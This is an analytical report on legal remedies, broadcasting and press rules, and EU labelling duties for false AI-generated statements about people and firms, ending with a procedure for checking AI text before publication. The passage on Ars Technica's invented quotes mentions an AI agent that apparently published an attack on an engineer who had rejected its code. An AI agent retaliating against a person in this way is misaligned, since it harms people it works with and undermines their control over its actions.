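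A cancelled booking can help show who saw a false statement about a performer and what harm it did, as a cancelled contract can for a business. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google, alleging that its AI falsely labelled him a sex offender and that he lost a concert as a result. The organiser can testify about what they read and when, and the court can use the lost fee as a starting point for damages. The fee probably understates the harm, because other organisers could have read the same claim and never called him. Canadian common law presumes damage from libel, so the lost concert should matter more to the amount he can recover than to whether he can sue.

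Most people will have less evidence. If an employer turns down the bookkeeper from the earlier example because of a chatbot's answer and doesn't tell her so, she has no evidence of why she didn't get the job.

Presumed damages exist partly for people in the bookkeeper's position, but they are not available everywhere. Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, but Tennessee does not. Google argued that Tennessee law applied to Starbuck and that he had not shown how the statements damaged his reputation. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee also accepts emotional distress as harm, and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. The bookkeeper could make a similar claim of distress, but only after finding out what the chatbot had told the employer.

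In its letter, Wolf River claimed presumed damages in addition to its actual losses. A state lawsuit over deceptive sales looks like a matter of public concern. If the court agrees, the company could recover its proven losses by showing negligence, but the constitutional rules on fault would require it to prove actual malice to get presumed damages. Google told reporters that it "acted quickly to fix it". PPC Land reports that on 11 November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the claim about a lawsuit, so it is unclear what Google fixed.

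In England, Wolf River would need to show serious financial loss. Three cancelled contracts might be enough, depending on the size of the company and whether the court accepts the company's explanation for the cancellations. An individual has to show serious harm to reputation, which need not involve money. One reader can be enough if an employer believes the accusation and rejects the person's job application. The threshold mainly excludes people who found a false answer about themselves and cannot show that anyone else took it seriously.

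Claimants who only want the statement to stop have a better chance under German law, because an injunction does not require proof of financial loss. Someone who discovers a falsehood early can therefore act before losing a customer. This seems sensible for AI text, because the harm may be easier to prevent than to trace.

### Damages, injunctions, corrections and settlements

**Damages** suit claimants like Wolf River best, because a court can compare the award with actual contracts. They are much harder to set for a damaged reputation. Keene's amended complaint gives a minimum of $2,500,000 on its first page but later asks for at least "$250.000.000", with periods instead of commas. Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint does not explain the difference. Starbuck wants $15 million from Google. These amounts reveal little about what a deployer might have to pay, since claimants choose them before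 any court has examined the evidence. An award also does not by itself stop the system from generating the same claim again.

An injunction is the obvious remedy while the false statement keeps appearing. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the Munich court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. American courts are far more reluctant to forbid speech, especially before a final ruling that it is false. Wolf River has taken a different approach and asked for an injunction under Minnesota's deceptive trade practices law. It also wants a declaration that Google must remove the statements, arguing that search engines will not take such material down without a court order.

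An injunction against the exact sentence in one overview would achieve little, since Wolf River's complaint quotes six versions of the same accusation. An order not to state or imply that the attorney general has sued the company would cover all six. But it would be harder to obey, because the deployer would have to recognise the accusation in text its system has not yet generated. It would also need an exception in case the attorney general ever did sue.

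**A published correction** works best when the deployer can reach the people who saw the original. A newspaper can print one for roughly the same readers. A note that appears the next time someone searches for Wolf River would reach future customers, but not those who have already signed with a competitor. If the logs identify the recipients, the deployer could write to them, although this would repeat the accusation to anyone who had missed it and might raise privacy objections. For the bookkeeper, a letter from the deployer to the employer could help more than a public statement, which would spread the accusation to people who had never heard it.

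The last option is to settle. Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expected few of these cases to reach trial, because a company in a weak position would rather settle than risk a verdict that encouraged others to sue. Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta ended in a settlement in August 2025. A settlement can come years before a judgment would and include terms a court might not order, such as regular tests of what the system generates about the claimant. But it leaves no ruling for the next claimant to rely on, and its terms are often confidential.

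Few AI defamation suits are known so far. PPC Land counted at least six in the United States in late 2025. The highest count available, from The Volokh Conspiracy, reached nine with Sergii Grybniak's claims against Google and X. Both counts include only lawsuits that somebody noticed, so they leave out complaints that companies resolved privately and people who never learned what a chatbot had said about them.

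## Applying press and broadcasting rules to AI-written text

Editors and broadcasters have duties that apply even if nobody sues. A reader can complain to a press council about a false statement that names nobody, and a broadcasting regulator can act without proof of damage. Press councils and broadcasting regulators have mostly applied their rules to AI text unchanged. Since August 2026, the European Union has also required deployers to label some AI-written text.

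### Due accuracy and the broadcaster's responsibility

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces a Broadcasting Code. Rule 5.1 requires "due accuracy" of news in any form, and Rule 5.2 requires broadcasters to correct significant mistakes quickly and on air. Ofcom's decision in *The Barry Marsh Show* (2026) did not involve AI, but it gives a good idea of how the regulator would treat an automated error.

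On 19 May 2026 the community station Radio Caroline announced the death of King Charles III, who was alive. A staff member doing maintenance on the studio computer had played some pre-recorded announcements out of curiosity. This put the recordings on air and cut off the presenter, who was working remotely. One included the claim that the news media had confirmed the death. Half an hour later the presenter apologised for "some information a little earlier" that was incorrect because of "a technical issue".

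Ofcom found a breach of both rules. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so the standard rises with the public interest in the subject. The station said nobody had meant to broadcast the files, but Ofcom held that the licensee is responsible even when an individual makes the error. Ofcom considered thirty minutes too long for such a serious mistake, and it found the apology inadequate because it did not properly acknowledge what the mistake was. The station also pointed out that volunteers run it and that only two people had complained, but this did not change the result.

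Suppose a station's AI system writes and voices a night-time bulletin that falsely says police have arrested a local headteacher. Under the same reasoning, the station is responsible, even though no employee chose the words or heard them. Nobody has to prove what anyone at the station knew, although proving this is the hardest part of many American libel claims. An apology for "a technical issue" would again be inadequate, because listeners would not learn from it that the headteacher was never arrested.

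The headteacher could also complain under Section Seven of the Code, which protects people and organisations from unjust or unfair treatment in programmes. A broadcaster that airs a significant allegation should normally give the person a timely chance to respond. If a system writes a bulletin and airs it a minute later, the person has no time to respond before the broadcast.

Outside the news, factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. Ofcom (2025) found that the BBC had broken this rule with a documentary about children in Gaza, which did not disclose that the narrator's father held a position in the Hamas-run administration. An outside company had made the film. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company knew about the father's position and did not tell the BBC, but Ofcom thought the BBC should have given the company more guidance. A broadcaster that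 buys scripts from an AI supplier would presumably find it just as hard to blame the supplier.

As a sanction, Ofcom ordered the BBC to broadcast a statement of Ofcom's findings on BBC2 at 9 p.m., the documentary's original channel and time (*Decision*, 2025). Ofcom can also forbid a repeat, impose a fine and, in the most serious cases, shorten or revoke a commercial licence. Many cases, like Radio Caroline's, end with a published finding.

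Ofcom has not written separate rules for AI. Its 2023 note to broadcasters, *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, covers text as well as images and voices. The note lists the existing rules on harm, accuracy, fairness and privacy, and advises broadcasters to consider whether their compliance processes need to change. Ofcom's current strategy paper (Ofcom, 2026) lets companies deploy AI without asking for approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. It also warns that AI can create unintentional inaccuracies that reduce trust, especially in news. This approach gives broadcasters little guidance on how much checking is enough.

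German law is more explicit about checking. The Interstate Media Treaty requires broadcasters to check news for truth and origin before airing it, with the care the circumstances demand. An unchecked AI bulletin could therefore break the German rule even if every sentence was correct, whereas Ofcom's Rule 5.1 is about what the audience heard. The treaty puts a similar duty on commercial news websites, and regional media authorities supervise those that have not joined a recognised self-regulatory body. British news websites, by contrast, can stay outside press regulation. Ruth Meyer, the head of the Saarland authority, coordinates the German authorities' shared work on AI. In *KI im Mediensektor*, Meyer (2026) describes trust as the currency of every democracy. Ofcom similarly justifies its accuracy rule by the audience's trust in broadcasters.

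### Press codes and a reprimand for an invented author

Press councils bind only the publishers that have agreed to follow them. In Britain, many newspapers have joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which applies the Editors' Code of Practice. Clause 1 of the current text (Editors' Code, 2026) requires the press to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information". The clause also requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and to give a fair opportunity to reply when reasonably called for (Editors' Code, *The Code in full*).

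Whether a newspaper took care with AI-written text depends on what it did before publication, so an editor who checked the text against its sources can cite that in response to a complaint. The duty to correct errors applies however careful the editor was. Publishers are also responsible for outside contributors, including people who are not journalists. A newspaper that loses a case must publish the ruling in full.

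In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO's standards policy officer, Steigenberger, says that it does not. The Code applies whatever tools a newsroom uses, and the publisher is always responsible. A public consultation on the Code ran until 10 April 2026, and the law firm Wiggin thought a revision might give AI more attention. Wiggin quotes IPSO's view that "people not technology should make the final decisions". That view goes further than Clause 1 of the Code, which does not require a human decision.

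The German Press Council, a voluntary body of publishers' and journalists' associations, made a small change to its code, whose preamble now states that members are ethically responsible for all editorial content, however they produce it, including any that is artificially generated (Deutscher Presserat, *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich*, 2024). The council saw no need to require labels on AI text, although newsrooms must mark AI images as symbolic. Ndlovu (2024) reports that South Africa's press council is stricter about the process and requires "human eyes and hands" to check any AI-generated material.

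In March 2026 the German Press Council reprimanded the website Business Insider for a first-person article about working from home with a toddler. The named mother presented as its author was an AI. The council's announcement, *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (Deutscher Presserat, 2026), lists serious breaches of the duties of truthfulness, care and correction. The newsroom had later deleted the article, but this evidently did not satisfy the duty to correct. People who had already read the article would not learn from its deletion that the author never existed.

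No libel court could have dealt with this case, because the article harmed no real person's reputation. A reprimand is the council's most severe measure, but it carries no fine.

The council judges human fabrications in the same way. Deutscher Presserat's *Mehrere Rügen für Nahost-Berichterstattung* reports that the council reprimanded Bild.de over a story about a casino robbery. The newsroom had made up a security guard's statements and several details of the crime, and cited a Swiss website that had not reported them. The council did not attribute the fabrications to AI, although the story closely resembles an AI Overview whose citation does not support it.

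Another reprimand from March 2026 is relevant to newsrooms that use AI to summarise other outlets. The Berliner Zeitung's website had reported that Afghans missed a connecting flight to Germany because they were shopping. In fact, they missed it because the airport had not provided a wheelchair that one of them needed. The website relied on a single report by another outlet and did not correct its article after that outlet reported that the accusation was false. The council considered this a serious breach of the duty of care. An editor who relies on an AI summary of a single report would be in an even weaker position, because the summary may add errors.

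### Which AI-written text needs a label in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers that use AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They must disclose that the text is artificial. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is also an exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

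The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, at once or one after another. A company's internal newsletter does not count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice and law enforcement, health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision. Fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions fall outside the rule.

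A label must be visible without effort, so a line in the terms of use is not enough. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, provides an icon with the letters "AI" and suggests placing it near the headline.

Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July, but Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that its delays for high-risk systems left the transparency duties in place. The regulation also gave providers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, but this extension does not help a newspaper that publishes unlabelled text. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but text published since then does, even if a model wrote it earlier. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide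 annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). A newspaper outside the EU can also be liable if it foresees readers in the EU.

### What counts as review and editorial responsibility

The Commission wants a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text, and treats checking the facts as a minimum. It is not enough to correct the spelling, have an editorial policy, let a second AI system check the first, or approve the text without engaging with it. If an AI system changes the substance after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

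Editorial responsibility is a separate condition. In the European Media Freedom Act, the EU's main law on media services, it means effective control over what a media service publishes and how it organises the content, whether or not national law makes the service liable for it. The Commission uses a somewhat different concept for the AI Act, under which somebody must hold "the ultimate legal responsibility" for publishing the text, including its review, and the public must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them. The responsible party can be an editor, an editorial board or the publishing company. It does not have to be part of the media, so a research centre can take responsibility for its blog and a listed company for its sustainability report.

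A deployer can choose whether to accept this kind of responsibility, which it cannot do with responsibility for libel. If it declines, it has to label the text, but the label does not remove its duty to comply with other laws.

### An automated match report and an automated crime report

Suppose a regional newspaper in the EU uses a language model to write amateur football reports from score sheets and short crime reports from police press releases.

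| Text | Does it need a label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match report, nobody reviews it | Probably not | An amateur result is seldom a subject of public debate |
| Match report, an editor checks it | No | The exception applies even if the match does raise a matter of public interest |
| Crime report, nobody reviews it | Yes | Law enforcement and justice are matters of public interest |
| Crime report, an editor checks it | No | The exception applies if the publisher also accepts editorial responsibility |

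The first answer is less safe than it looks, because a report becomes one on a matter of public interest if the model writes, for example, that the referee took a bribe or that the police are investigating racist abuse of a player. The newspaper cannot know which reports contain such claims unless somebody reads them, so it would be simpler to label every report that no editor has checked.

Suppose the police announce that they have charged a baker with assault, and the model writes that a court has convicted him. Publishing the report unreviewed but labeled complies with Article 50(4), but the label does not help the baker. He can still sue, and in Germany he can also complain to the press council if the newspaper follows its code. Fixing only a comma does not count as review in the Commission's sense. An editor who compares the report with the press release will probably notice the mistake.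 If the system later changes "charged" to "convicted" in the approved headline, the newspaper may not know that it needs a label again.

Whether either report needs a label depends on its subject and the review it received, not on whether it is true. Naming the wrong scorer breaks no rule in the AI Act, but under a press code it is an inaccuracy, though perhaps not a significant one.

### Does the exception reward nominal review?

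An editor who approves two hundred crime reports in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If that counts as review, the newspaper avoids an AI label that might put readers off, and readers may assume that somebody checked the facts.

The Commission's guidelines are clearly meant to prevent publishers from approving AI-written articles unread, but this practice would be difficult to prove. The code of practice lets media companies rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy, a named responsible party and an overview of the staff they assign to review, but do not have to document the review of individual texts. An authority that suspects a newspaper of the practice may find little evidence beyond the editors' word. A court could also read the Act more leniently than the Commission does, since Article 50(4) requires "a process" of review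 without specifying how thorough it must be.

Requiring a record of every review would help less than one might expect, because an editor can tick a box in a log as easily as press an approval button. Regular inspection of newsroom records by a public authority would also raise concerns about press freedom. Comparing the number of reviewers with the number of articles seems a better test. It does not show how a particular article was reviewed, but it can make a claim of careful review implausible.

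Publishers also take a risk when they falsely claim to have reviewed a text. If the baker sues, the newspaper cannot easily argue that no employee had seen the sentence about a conviction. Either an editor checked the report and missed an obvious contradiction with the press release, or the newspaper published without a required label. But this deterrent depends on somebody suing. An invented figure for hospital waiting times defames nobody, so a publisher risks less by skipping the review.

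Some people object to the exception even when the review is real. A June 2026 commentary in the German newspaper taz, about a case at the Tagesspiegel, argued that secretly AI-written texts endanger trust in journalism. On that view, readers should know about the AI whether or not an editor checked its work. But a label on every AI-written article would not show whether anyone had carefully checked it, which matters more than who drafted it to a reader deciding whether to believe an accusation. The objection about nominal review is a better argument for stricter enforcement than for abolishing the exception.

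### Chatbots and search summaries run by technology companies

Press and broadcasting codes mostly do not apply to AI companies. Google does not need a broadcasting licence to show an AI Overview, and press councils have authority only over publishers that accept their codes. Ofcom has powers over online services, and its 2026 strategy paper describes Ofcom as the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into Grok, but that investigation concerns sexualised images, not false statements. Ofcom is also extending broadcast-style rules to large streaming services, according to SCL's *Ofcom consults on new content and accessibility standards for streaming services* (2026), but a chatbot's text answer is not a streamed programme.

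Press and broadcasting codes apply when a newsroom uses AI-written text. If a radio presenter reads out an AI Overview, the station is responsible for it, and an AI summary at the top of a newspaper's own article is editorial material. A newspaper's chatbot is a harder case, because its answers appear under the newspaper's name but no editor sees them first. The preamble to the German Press Code covers all editorial content regardless of how the newsroom makes it, which suggests that the German Press Council could accept a complaint about such a chatbot.

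Article 50(4) covers technology companies in principle, but the Commission excludes a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. "Published" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in defamation law. If a chatbot tells one employer that a bookkeeper embezzled money, the statement may be a published libel, but Article 50(4) does not require it to be labelled.

It is less clear whether AI Overviews fit the Commission's definition. Google's system composes them in response to a search, like a chatbot's answer. But if many people search for the same firm and see the same text, they are reading it one after another, which the definition includes. However, the wording can change between searches, as it did for the Munich publishers within six days. Grok's public replies on X fit the definition better because anyone can read them. If Grok generated the same claim about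 Campact today, xAI would probably have to label the reply, since no editor reviews it.

The Council of the EU (2026) text of the recent amendments gives the Commission, rather than national authorities, the power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large search engines. The Commission would start from the risk assessments that the companies running these search engines already carry out under the Digital Services Act.

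Other parts of Article 50 do apply to chatbots. The provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text so that software can detect it. Neither duty concerns accuracy, so Google could have complied with the labelling rule by marking the Munich overviews as AI-written while leaving every accusation against the publishers in place.

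## Checking AI text before publication

A label would not have made the Munich overviews accurate, but comparing them with the linked pages before display could have exposed the errors.

None of the rulings so far prescribes how a deployer should check its text. The questions that courts ask, and the failures that have become public, suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Sort texts by the harm an error could do.
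2. Trace every claim about a named person or firm to a source that supports it.
3. Have a named editor approve the text.
4. Keep the prompt, the sources and the draft.
5. Keep testing samples of what the system produces.

Many deployers publish more text than their staff can read, so they need the first step to decide which text is worth putting through the next two. Records help staff find the cause of an error afterwards, and sampling gives them a rough estimate of how many errors still get through.

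### Sorting texts by the harm an error could do

What matters here is how bad the worst plausible mistake would be, not how likely it is. A wrong kick-off time annoys some football fans. Turning a charge into a conviction can cost a baker his business, even if the model does it only once a year. A regional newspaper might sort its texts like this:

| Worst plausible result of an error | Examples | Check before publication |
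|---|---|---|
| It ruins a person or firm | Crime, court cases, misconduct, insolvency | An editor traces every claim |
| Readers lose money, health or rights | Medicines, benefits, voting rules | An editor checks figures, dates and where a rule applies |
| It embarrasses the newspaper | Book lists, match reports | Somebody checks that the people, titles and events exist |
| Hardly anyone minds | Television listings | Samples only |

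The second row covers errors that defame no one but harm the people who believe them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

A model can invent a bribe in a match report, so sorting by topic is not enough. The newspaper can also run the finished text through a program that looks for names near words such as "arrested" or "fraud" and holds those texts for an editor. The program will hold many harmless reports and miss accusations in unusual wording. Checking each harmless report takes a few minutes, which seems reasonable.

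Apple apparently did no such sorting when it launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that condenses several phone notifications into one short text, in Britain in December 2024. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* quotes a summary of BBC alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and continued with an item about a Syrian mother. Mangione had not shot himself; police had arrested him over the killing of a health insurance executive in New York. The alert carried the BBC's name, although the BBC had published no such story.

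Apple's model wrote the misleading headline discussed in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, understood that the model ran on the phone itself. He also passed on a second example, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested". He concluded that nobody should use such a model to summarize headlines without human review.

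That is good advice for a newsroom, but Apple could hardly have had an editor read summaries that each phone writes from its owner's alerts. But it could have had phones display headlines about crimes, deaths and arrests unchanged, since these are fairly easy to recognise and already short.

Apple declined to comment, according to Class FM's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, so the BBC made the first public correction by reporting that the story was false. Apple later withdrew the news summaries. The BBC had good reason to object. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, cites a survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

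### Tracing each claim to a source

For each claim about a named person or firm, the editor finds the passage that supports it. The passage has to be about the same person or firm, and it has to support the claim as strongly as it is worded. Microsoft's summary about the two men called Battle would have failed the first requirement. The claim about Sergii Grybniak would have failed the second, because it presented an allegation as a court ruling. A working link doesn't show that a source meets either requirement, as Wolf River Electric's complaint illustrates.

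Quotations are the easiest claims to trace, because an editor can search the source for the words. Yet on 13 February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published invented quotations in an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. He had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The article attributed the quotations to Shambaugh's blog. In a comment that Techdirt reprints, he replied that they "were not written by me, never existed", and that the site had not contacted him.

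The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Apparently nobody searched the blog for the quoted words, which would have taken a minute or two. Benj Edwards, one of the article's authors, was the site's senior AI reporter, and the site had a written policy on AI, but neither his expertise nor the policy made up for not checking the quotes against the blog.

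TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down two days later and replaced it with an editor's note. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The site's editors had also reviewed recent work and found no further cases. This correction is much better than Radio Caroline's apology for a technical issue, because readers could learn from it what was false and how it got into the article. The site dismissed Edwards, according to Futurism.

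The EBU had journalists examine 1,053 AI answers that contained direct quotes, and they found significant problems with the quotes in 12%. In one, the search assistant Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she had complained of "savage pay cuts". An automatic text search would have caught that error, but it would have missed one in which ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky. Those words were in the source, so somebody also has to check who said them.

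Paraphrases are harder to check because there is no exact wording to look for. Peter Sullivan is a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. According to ChatGPT, the police reopened their investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article behind the answer reported that they had begun while his appeal was still under way. Because the conviction, the exoneration and the new investigation were all real, a hurried editor would probably have approved the sentence. The BBC journalist who reviewed it thought it was unfair to the police and likely to lead to a complaint.

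### Approval by an editor who has read the text

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published "Heat Index", a 64-page guide to the summer. More than half the books on its reading list did not exist. Most of the named authors were real, which made the titles plausible. The list included a nonexistent thriller by the science fiction writer Andy Weir about a programmer who discovers that an AI has become conscious. The last five books on the list were real, according to CBS News, though some were decades old. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had published the same guide three days earlier.

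Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reports that freelance writer Marco Buscaglia wrote the guide for King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. Buscaglia admitted using AI and not checking its output. King Features had a strict policy against AI-written material and said he had not disclosed his use of AI. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* explains that the Sun-Times's circulation department then bought the guide to save money.

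Each buyer seems to have assumed that the seller had checked. A spokesman for Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The company had thought a review unnecessary because the guide came from a newspaper publisher. The Inquirer's newsroom had no part in the guide either, and Bauder could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing it. An editor who had to put their name to the list might not have known Weir's novels, but would have had a reason to look one up.

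A book blogger pointed out the fake books on Instagram on the Monday evening. In a short first response the next morning, the Sun-Times defended its newsroom and promised to look into the matter. Its statement later that day was clearer: "To our great disappointment, that list recommended books that do not exist." Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* quotes this statement and the newspaper's explanation that a freelancer had used an AI agent. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, the chief executive, Melissa Bell, apologised for not telling readers that the guide came from outside the newsroom, and subscribers did not have to pay for the edition.

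Nine days later the newspaper reported more errors in the guide, and Bell published an apology of about 2,400 words, which itself needed a correction. Editors must now review licensed content before the paper prints it.

An approval can also become a formality. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* is an AI-drafted article on a business news site. A disclosure statement names the editorial director, Mark Walker, as the person who checked the facts, edited the article and signed it off. This is good practice because readers with a complaint know whom to write to. But the headline exaggerates the findings, since Full Fact called the picture mixed and found that chatbots answered many of its questions accurately. The disclosure also describes the draft's source as "the company's announcement", although Full Fact is a charity, which suggests that the wording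 is standard and nobody adapts it. These faults are small, and human headline writers exaggerate too, but an editor who had just compared the headline with the report might have softened it.

The approval record should include which version the editor read and what they compared it with. In the European Union, this record can also help a newsroom justify leaving off the AI label.

An editor or lawyer can approve the rules a chatbot follows, but not each answer it gives. For example, a rule might require the chatbot to decline questions about private people's criminal records, or to display an accusation only with the passage that supports it. Approving rules is weaker protection than approving each answer because nobody has read the actual sentences, so the deployer has to rely more on testing.

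### Keeping the prompt and the draft

Without records, it may be impossible to tell whether an AI system caused an error. Dave Fanning's claim against Microsoft and the news network BNN is an example. According to The Irish Times (2024), Microsoft's portal MSN displayed an article on 11 October 2023 headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a photograph of Fanning. The article did not name the accused, a different broadcaster whose identity was under legal restrictions and whom the court later acquitted. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that the article mentioned alleged sexual activities with a child under twelve.

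BNN, which the Irish Times describes as a Hong Kong entity, allegedly supplied the article to MSN. No one checked whether the picture showed the man in the story. The picture should have made any editor suspicious, because the press was not allowed to identify that man.

AI's role in the case is less certain than some accounts suggest. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that at the start of the lawsuit Fanning's solicitors believed an AI program for aggregating stories had malfunctioned and added his picture. The article carried a reporter's name, but that does not show who chose the picture. To confirm or refute the solicitors' belief, BNN and Microsoft would need records of which system chose it and whether anyone approved it.

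The court heard that the article was removed the day after it appeared. Deleting it did not by itself correct the record, as was also true in the case of Business Insider's invented author.

A useful record contains the prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, the model's version, the documents it retrieved, the first draft, later changes and the name of whoever approved the text. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a baker was convicted, it can use the record to see whether the model introduced the error or an editor did while shortening a headline. Newspapers can ask freelancers for the same material. Buscaglia assembled his guide in February, three months before it ran, so there was plenty of time to ask him where he found the books.

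Records can also hurt the deployer. If an editor writes "can't find this anywhere" beside an accusation about a politician and the newspaper prints the accusation anyway, the note would be strong evidence of actual malice. Some lawyers may therefore prefer to keep fewer records. But without records, a deployer has only its employees' memories to show that it took care, and it can't easily find out whether the same prompt has caused other errors.

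### How often AI answers about the news are wrong

The most detailed public baseline for testing is the EBU's joint study with the BBC. In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. A problem counted as significant if it materially affected the answer, which for accuracy meant that the error could materially mislead a reader.

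Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45% had at least one significant problem:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems, such as a missing source or one that does not support the claim beside it, explain most of Gemini's poor result. The assistants hardly differed on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. The accuracy figure is more relevant to a libel case, but an editor tracing claims will find the sourcing problems first.

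The rate also depended heavily on the question. Of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 9% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of those about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. A deployer that covers breaking news should expect more errors than one that answers questions about geography.

These figures have limits. The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were using, so they may have judged its use strictly. The prompts included a request to use that reporting where possible, which most people don't make. Above all, the models are old, and the assistants were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. That comparison covers only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in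 the second. It may also understate the improvement, because the first round used mostly paid versions.

According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, so it probably had nothing newer of the same kind. Two smaller tests from 2026 give more recent but mostly qualitative results.

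Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of them repeated the main misinformation on the sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated rules or figures as current. A few answers were also inconsistent from one day to the next. A deployer should therefore keep testing questions that the system has previously answered correctly.

The radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how AI tools respond to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A model that does well as a chatbot may therefore do less well in search summaries, so the deployer should test the finished product with its own search tool and instructions.

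Models also rarely decline to answer. In the EBU's study, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The study cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun to search the web. It also cites OpenAI researchers who blame the way developers train and test models, because a guess can score points while "I don't know" cannot. Most answers in these tests were not blind guesses, but a low refusal rate is dangerous when someone asks about a lawsuit that never happened, because the model may invent details.

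A deployer can test for false statements by asking the system about invented lawsuits against real local firms and counting how often it describes one, without showing the answers to anyone outside the test. The deployer should also let the system return no summary, which is often the right result when a search finds nothing about the person being searched for.

### How much human review catches

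Suppose a news service produces 400 AI summaries a day and 2% of them, or 8, are seriously wrong. These numbers are invented, and 2% is far below the rates in the EBU's study. If editors review all 400 and catch 75% of the errors, 2 seriously wrong summaries are published. If they review only 40, chosen at random, those contain 0.8 errors on average. The editors catch 0.6 of them, and 7.4 are published.

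The number of errors left after review is *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*), where *N* is the number of texts, *e* is the error rate, *r* is the share of texts that editors review, and *c* is the share of errors they catch in those texts. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed texts.

If the service reviews only a tenth of its 400 daily summaries, it can prevent more harm by choosing those in which an error would do the most damage. Suppose 40 summaries accuse a named person or firm, and these contain 3 of the day's 8 errors. Editors who catch 75% of the errors they review would catch 2.25 of the 3 on average. That leaves 5.75 errors in total, but only 0.75 in the summaries most likely to cause serious harm. Reviewing all 400 would be safer, but at five minutes each it would take 33 hours a day, or more than four full shifts. If editors had only one minute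 per summary, they would presumably catch much less than 75% of errors.

Random samples are still necessary for measuring the error rate, because the accusations are not typical of the other 360 summaries, but the sampling has to continue for several days. With these numbers, editors who read 40 random summaries a day would find no error on about 55% of days, even though the system produces an average of 8 errors a day, so a manager learns very little from one day without a detected error. The chance of finding none in five days is about 5%.

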